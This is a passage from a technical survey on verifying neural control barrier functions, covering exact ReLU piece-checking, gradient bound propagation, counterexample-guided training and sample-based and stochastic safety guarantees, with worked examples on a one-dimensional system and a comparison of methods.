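- At every state with h ≥ 0, some admissible input satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Many proofs check the second statement only on the boundary, where it becomes dh/dt ≥ 0. This shows that some controller can keep the system in the set, but not that a filter with a particular γ always has a solution. If a strong wind in the middle of the set pushes the system outwards faster than γh allows, the filter has no solution there, even though the condition holds on the boundary.

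### A failure between two samples

Suppose a point moves along a line according to dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, and crashes if it reaches x = 2. The further the point is from zero, the faster it drifts away. Full opposing input, u = −1, can hold the point at x = 1 but not beyond it.

Suppose a learner trains on states 0.1 apart and arrives at h = 1.02 − x. With γ = 1, every sample up to x = 1.0 satisfies the condition. The next sample, at 1.1, is outside the set, so the condition does not apply to it. The only states where no input satisfies the condition lie between 1.01 and 1.02, and the shortfall there is at most 0.02.

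If the point starts at 0.5 and the controller always pushes right, the filter slows the point as it nears the boundary. After 3.3 seconds the point passes x = 1, beyond which no input can bring it back, but the filter still finds a solution. About 4 seconds after the start, at x = 1.01, the filter can no longer find one. Even under full input to the left, the point's distance from x = 1 then doubles every 0.7 seconds, and the point crashes 4.6 seconds later.

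Lowering h by 0.02 would have made it valid, but the designer has to know about the error. The grid check with a steepness limit would find the error, but the grid is small enough to compute only when the system has few state variables.

### Following the flat pieces of a ReLU network

Many learned barriers are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron is either on or off, and as long as this pattern stays the same across the network, the output is a linear function wᵀx + b. The state space therefore splits into regions with flat sides, and the boundary h = 0 consists of flat pieces, one for each region it crosses. On each piece the gradient is a constant w, so the proof must show that every state there has an admissible input u with wᵀ(f + gu) ≥ 0.

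The difficulty lies where pieces meet. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give this example, with no limit on u:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,  h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

The set is a diamond, and a suitable u exists on each of its four sides because u appears in dh/dt. At the top corner, (0, 1), staying within the right side requires a strong push to the left, and staying within the left side requires the opposite. The system leaves through the corner because x₂ grows at a rate of 5, which u cannot change. Random samples would almost certainly miss this failure because the corners have no area.

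The method first divides the state space into boxes and keeps those in which h could be zero. For each remaining box, it lists the on-off patterns that could occur and uses linear programs to discard those that never touch the boundary. It then runs a nonlinear optimisation on each piece that is left, and on each intersection of pieces, to look for a violation.

The dynamics must be known and control-affine, but the controller need not be fixed, which avoids false alarms. For an aircraft steering around a tree trunk, one learned barrier failed under the intended controller, with dh/dt = −1.30 at a state almost on the boundary. With no steering, dh/dt was slightly positive there, so a filter could have kept the aircraft safe.

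Run times ranged from 0.3 seconds for a system with two state variables to 3.9 hours for a spacecraft with six. The spacecraft's network had three layers of 32 neurons, and 207,405 pieces to check. The spacecraft's equations of motion were linear, which makes each piece easier to check than it would be for most robots.

A follow-up, *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), reduces both the number of pieces and the work on each. It adds a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the on-off patterns of nearby states on the boundary. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, this cut the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627, while the set still covered as much of the safe region.

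To find the pieces, SEEV starts from one that lies between a safe state and an unsafe one, then switches one neuron at a time to reach its neighbours. It tries quick sufficient tests first and turns to the exact conditions only if those fail. Verification took 60 seconds for the larger of two spacecraft networks, compared with 299 for the 2023 method. On a system with eight state variables it took at most 22 seconds, while the earlier method ran for more than three hours without finishing. (The earlier method had managed the same system in 4 and 35 seconds, but with networks of a single hidden layer.)

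Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the 2023 proof holds only if the nonlinear solver finds the true optimum every time, and that solvers often stop at a worse one. They fix the controller in advance and prove that it is then enough to check wᵀf ≥ 0 on every piece, including its edges, without treating the intersections separately. This makes sense because a single continuous controller must apply the same input on both sides of a corner. Ten regions that meet at a point can form 1,023 combinations, but the new test covers at most ten pieces.

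The test can also refute a barrier, and it found seven of 24 trained networks invalid. The 2023 method could verify only five of the 24 and could not refute any. The new test verified or refuted all 24, but the slowest case, with six state variables and two layers of 12 neurons, took 8.6 hours. Because the test uses a fixed controller, passing proves that the set is controlled invariant, but if a network fails, another controller might still keep the system inside the set.

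### Bounding the slope of the network

Instead of visiting every piece, a verifier can bound h and its gradient over a whole box of states. Take the point on the line again, with a small network whose boundary is at 0.9:

h = 1.3 − max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

On the box from 0.4 to 1.2, the second neuron may be on or off, so the slope of h lies between −2 and −1. Under full opposing input, the point's velocity, x − 1, lies between −0.6 and 0.2. These bounds allow dh/dt, the product of slope and velocity, to be as low as −0.4, so they don't prove that dh/dt ≥ 0 at the boundary. The box is therefore split at 0.8. On the left half, h is always positive, so there is no boundary to check. On the right half, the bound is still −0.4, so that half is split again at 1.0. From 0.8 to 1.0, the slope is exactly −2 and the velocity is never positive, so dh/dt ≥ 0, as required. Beyond 1.0, h is negative,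 so there is no boundary left to check and the proof is complete.

*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) verifies barrier functions that are larger ReLU networks. The method uses the chain rule to carry bounds on the network's slope backwards through the layers, and it bounds the known dynamics by linear functions of the state. These linear functions give a tighter final bound than fixed intervals would.

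The tests used robots with three, four and six state variables. The method was faster overall than the two it was compared with, and it proved more of the boundary. It proved 70 to 78% of the boundary boxes for the robot with three variables, about 40% for the one with four, and 34 to 48% for the one with six. Even 78% does not prove that the region is safe, because the system could leave through any box that fails. Some of the remaining boxes may contain real violations, and in others the bounds may be too loose.

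Ren and colleagues also object that treating the slope of a ReLU as a step from 0 to 1 is not rigorous at the corners. The objection seems less serious where a neuron can switch inside a box, because the bounds then cover both slopes.

Smooth networks have no corners, but their slope changes everywhere. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, handle these by bounding the gradient between two linear functions of the state. The barrier condition multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, and a product of two linear functions is not linear. A standard trick gets around this. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

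ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The verifier evaluates the resulting bound on triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits the longest edge whenever the bound is inconclusive. Bounds in the opposite direction can prove that a violation exists.

This method checks the whole set, not just its boundary, so a filter with the tested γ always has a solution. It fully verified all six test networks, for systems with two to four state variables, in 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes on an old graphics card. The general-purpose solver dReal took 635 seconds on the network that this method verified in 1.7 seconds. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) derives tighter gradient bounds from the exact shape of activation functions such as tanh.

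### Training on the counterexamples

When a check fails, the learner adds the violating state to its training samples, retrains the network and sends the new version back to the verifier. For the point on the line, the verifier would return a state such as x = 1.02, and retraining would move the network's boundary inwards. SEEV works this way, and the method of Vertovec and colleagues can supply the counterexamples for such a loop.

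*Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) combines the loop with sum-of-squares verification, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

Like the polynomial search of Jagtap and colleagues, the loop may never finish, because correcting the network at one state can make it fail at another. The proof comes entirely from the last check, so a network that still fails it is uncertified, no matter how many rounds of corrections it has been through.

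### A guarantee from sampled steps

All of these methods start from equations of motion. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses only recordings of single steps (a state, an input and the next state) and an upper bound L on how fast the next state can change as the state and input change.

The recorded states become the corners of a mesh of triangles. On each triangle h is linear, so its values at the corners determine it completely, and the optimiser chooses these values directly. At every corner, some recorded input must satisfy

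h(next) ≥ κh(now) + bLc.

Here b is the steepest slope of h, and c is the largest distance between two corners of the triangle, including the difference between their inputs. The factor κ has the same role as 1 − η, and it must be nonnegative but may differ between triangles.

Checking the corners also covers the states in between, because a state inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners and the controller can apply the same weighted average of their inputs. The value of h at the next step is then at most bLc below the corners' average, and the margin already allows for this difference. So h(next) ≥ κh(now) holds with certainty everywhere in the triangle, and a state with h ≥ 0 stays in the set.

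The margin can greatly shrink the region that the method certifies. In steps of a tenth of a second, the point on the line roughly follows x(next) = 1.1x + 0.1u, for which L is about 1.1. Let h = r − |x|. At the edge x = r, full opposing input gives h(next) = 0.1(1 − r), which must be at least 1.1c. The true limit is r = 1. The method can certify r = 0.89 when recorded states are 0.01 apart and about 0.99 when they are 0.001 apart, but nothing when they are 0.1 apart.

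Strong and colleagues demonstrated the method on systems with two state variables. Choosing h and κ together is a non-convex problem, which they solve as a series of convex ones, so the set they find may not be the largest. The optimisation can also indicate where more samples would enlarge the set.

The guarantee depends on L, which Strong and colleagues argue can be estimated from data. But recordings cannot determine L with certainty, just as they cannot determine the norm of a Gaussian process residual with certainty. Calling the guarantee "deterministic" is justified if L comes from physics, but if L is estimated from the same recordings, the guarantee is only as certain as that estimate.

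### When the model is learned

When the equations of motion come from a Gaussian process or another learned model with an error bound, the verifier has to prove the tightened barrier condition, with a margin computed from that bound. For example, if the drift of the point on the line is uncertain by 0.1, h = 1 − x is no longer valid, and the best provable boundary moves from 1 to 0.9.

The bounding methods can handle model error most easily, because they already replace the dynamics with an upper and a lower bound, and the error only widens the gap between them. Vertovec and colleagues explicitly allow dynamics given by a neural network, or known only through a limit on their steepness. A proof for a neural network model applies to the real machine only if it also accounts for the model's error. The exact ReLU methods, as published, assume known equations. A margin for model error would be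 simple to include, since the gradient is constant on each piece and the margin there depends only on the error bound.

The proof then inherits the probability of the error bound, which must be a uniform bound, one that holds at every state at once.

Random disturbances change the kind of guarantee. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, and sooner or later it can push a system out of any bounded set. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, therefore bound the probability of a violation within T steps. Their barrier B is never negative, and small values are safe. It must satisfy three conditions:

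- B is at most η at every starting state.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any state, some input keeps the expected increase of B in one step at or below c.

The expected value of B after T steps is then at most η + cT, and so is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within those steps. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the risk is at most 3% over 200 steps. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 101%, so it no longer provides a guarantee.

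Schön and colleagues do not need to know the equations of motion. They estimate the expected next value of B from recorded trajectories, giving more weight to recorded states that resemble the current one, and require the third condition to hold for every distribution close enough to the estimate. They write B as a finite sum of sines and cosines, so they can search for it with a linear program when the controller is fixed. One of their two case studies uses a neural network as the controller. Instead of a steepness limit, they assume that the dynamics are simple enough relative to a chosen kernel. This assumption may suit more systems, but it is as hard to confirm from data as the assumptions behind Gaussian process bounds.

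### Size, dimension and strength of the guarantee

| Method | State variables tested | Run time | Knowledge of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method of 2023 | 2 to 8 | 0.3 s to 3.9 h | Equations |
| SEEV | 2 to 8 | 0.4 s to 60 s | Equations |
| Ren and colleagues | 2 to 6 | 4 s to 8.6 h | Equations and a fixed controller |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 to 6, boundary only partly proved | Less than two earlier methods | Equations |
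| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 1.7 s to 36 min | Equations, or bounds on them |
| Strong and colleagues | 2 | A series of convex problems | Recorded steps and L |

The times come from different machines and networks, so they indicate scale but cannot be used to rank the methods. SEEV's times are short partly because its networks were trained to be easy to verify.

A larger set is harder to prove valid. At the edge of the largest possible set, the best input barely satisfies the condition, so any looseness in a bound makes the check fail. For the point on the line, a boundary at 0.9 leaves 0.1 of the input to spare, and boxes about 0.1 wide are small enough. A boundary at 0.99 leaves only 0.01 and needs boxes ten times narrower, which means a million times as many boxes on a uniform grid with six state variables. Splitting only the boxes where the check is inconclusive saves much of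 this work, but those boxes lie near the edge of the largest possible set, the region a designer enlarges the set to include.

None of these proofs covers a system nearly as large as the humanoid with 29 joints or the race car with 45 state variables. For machines of that size, a designer has to rely on tests of the finished controller or on a simulated backup policy.
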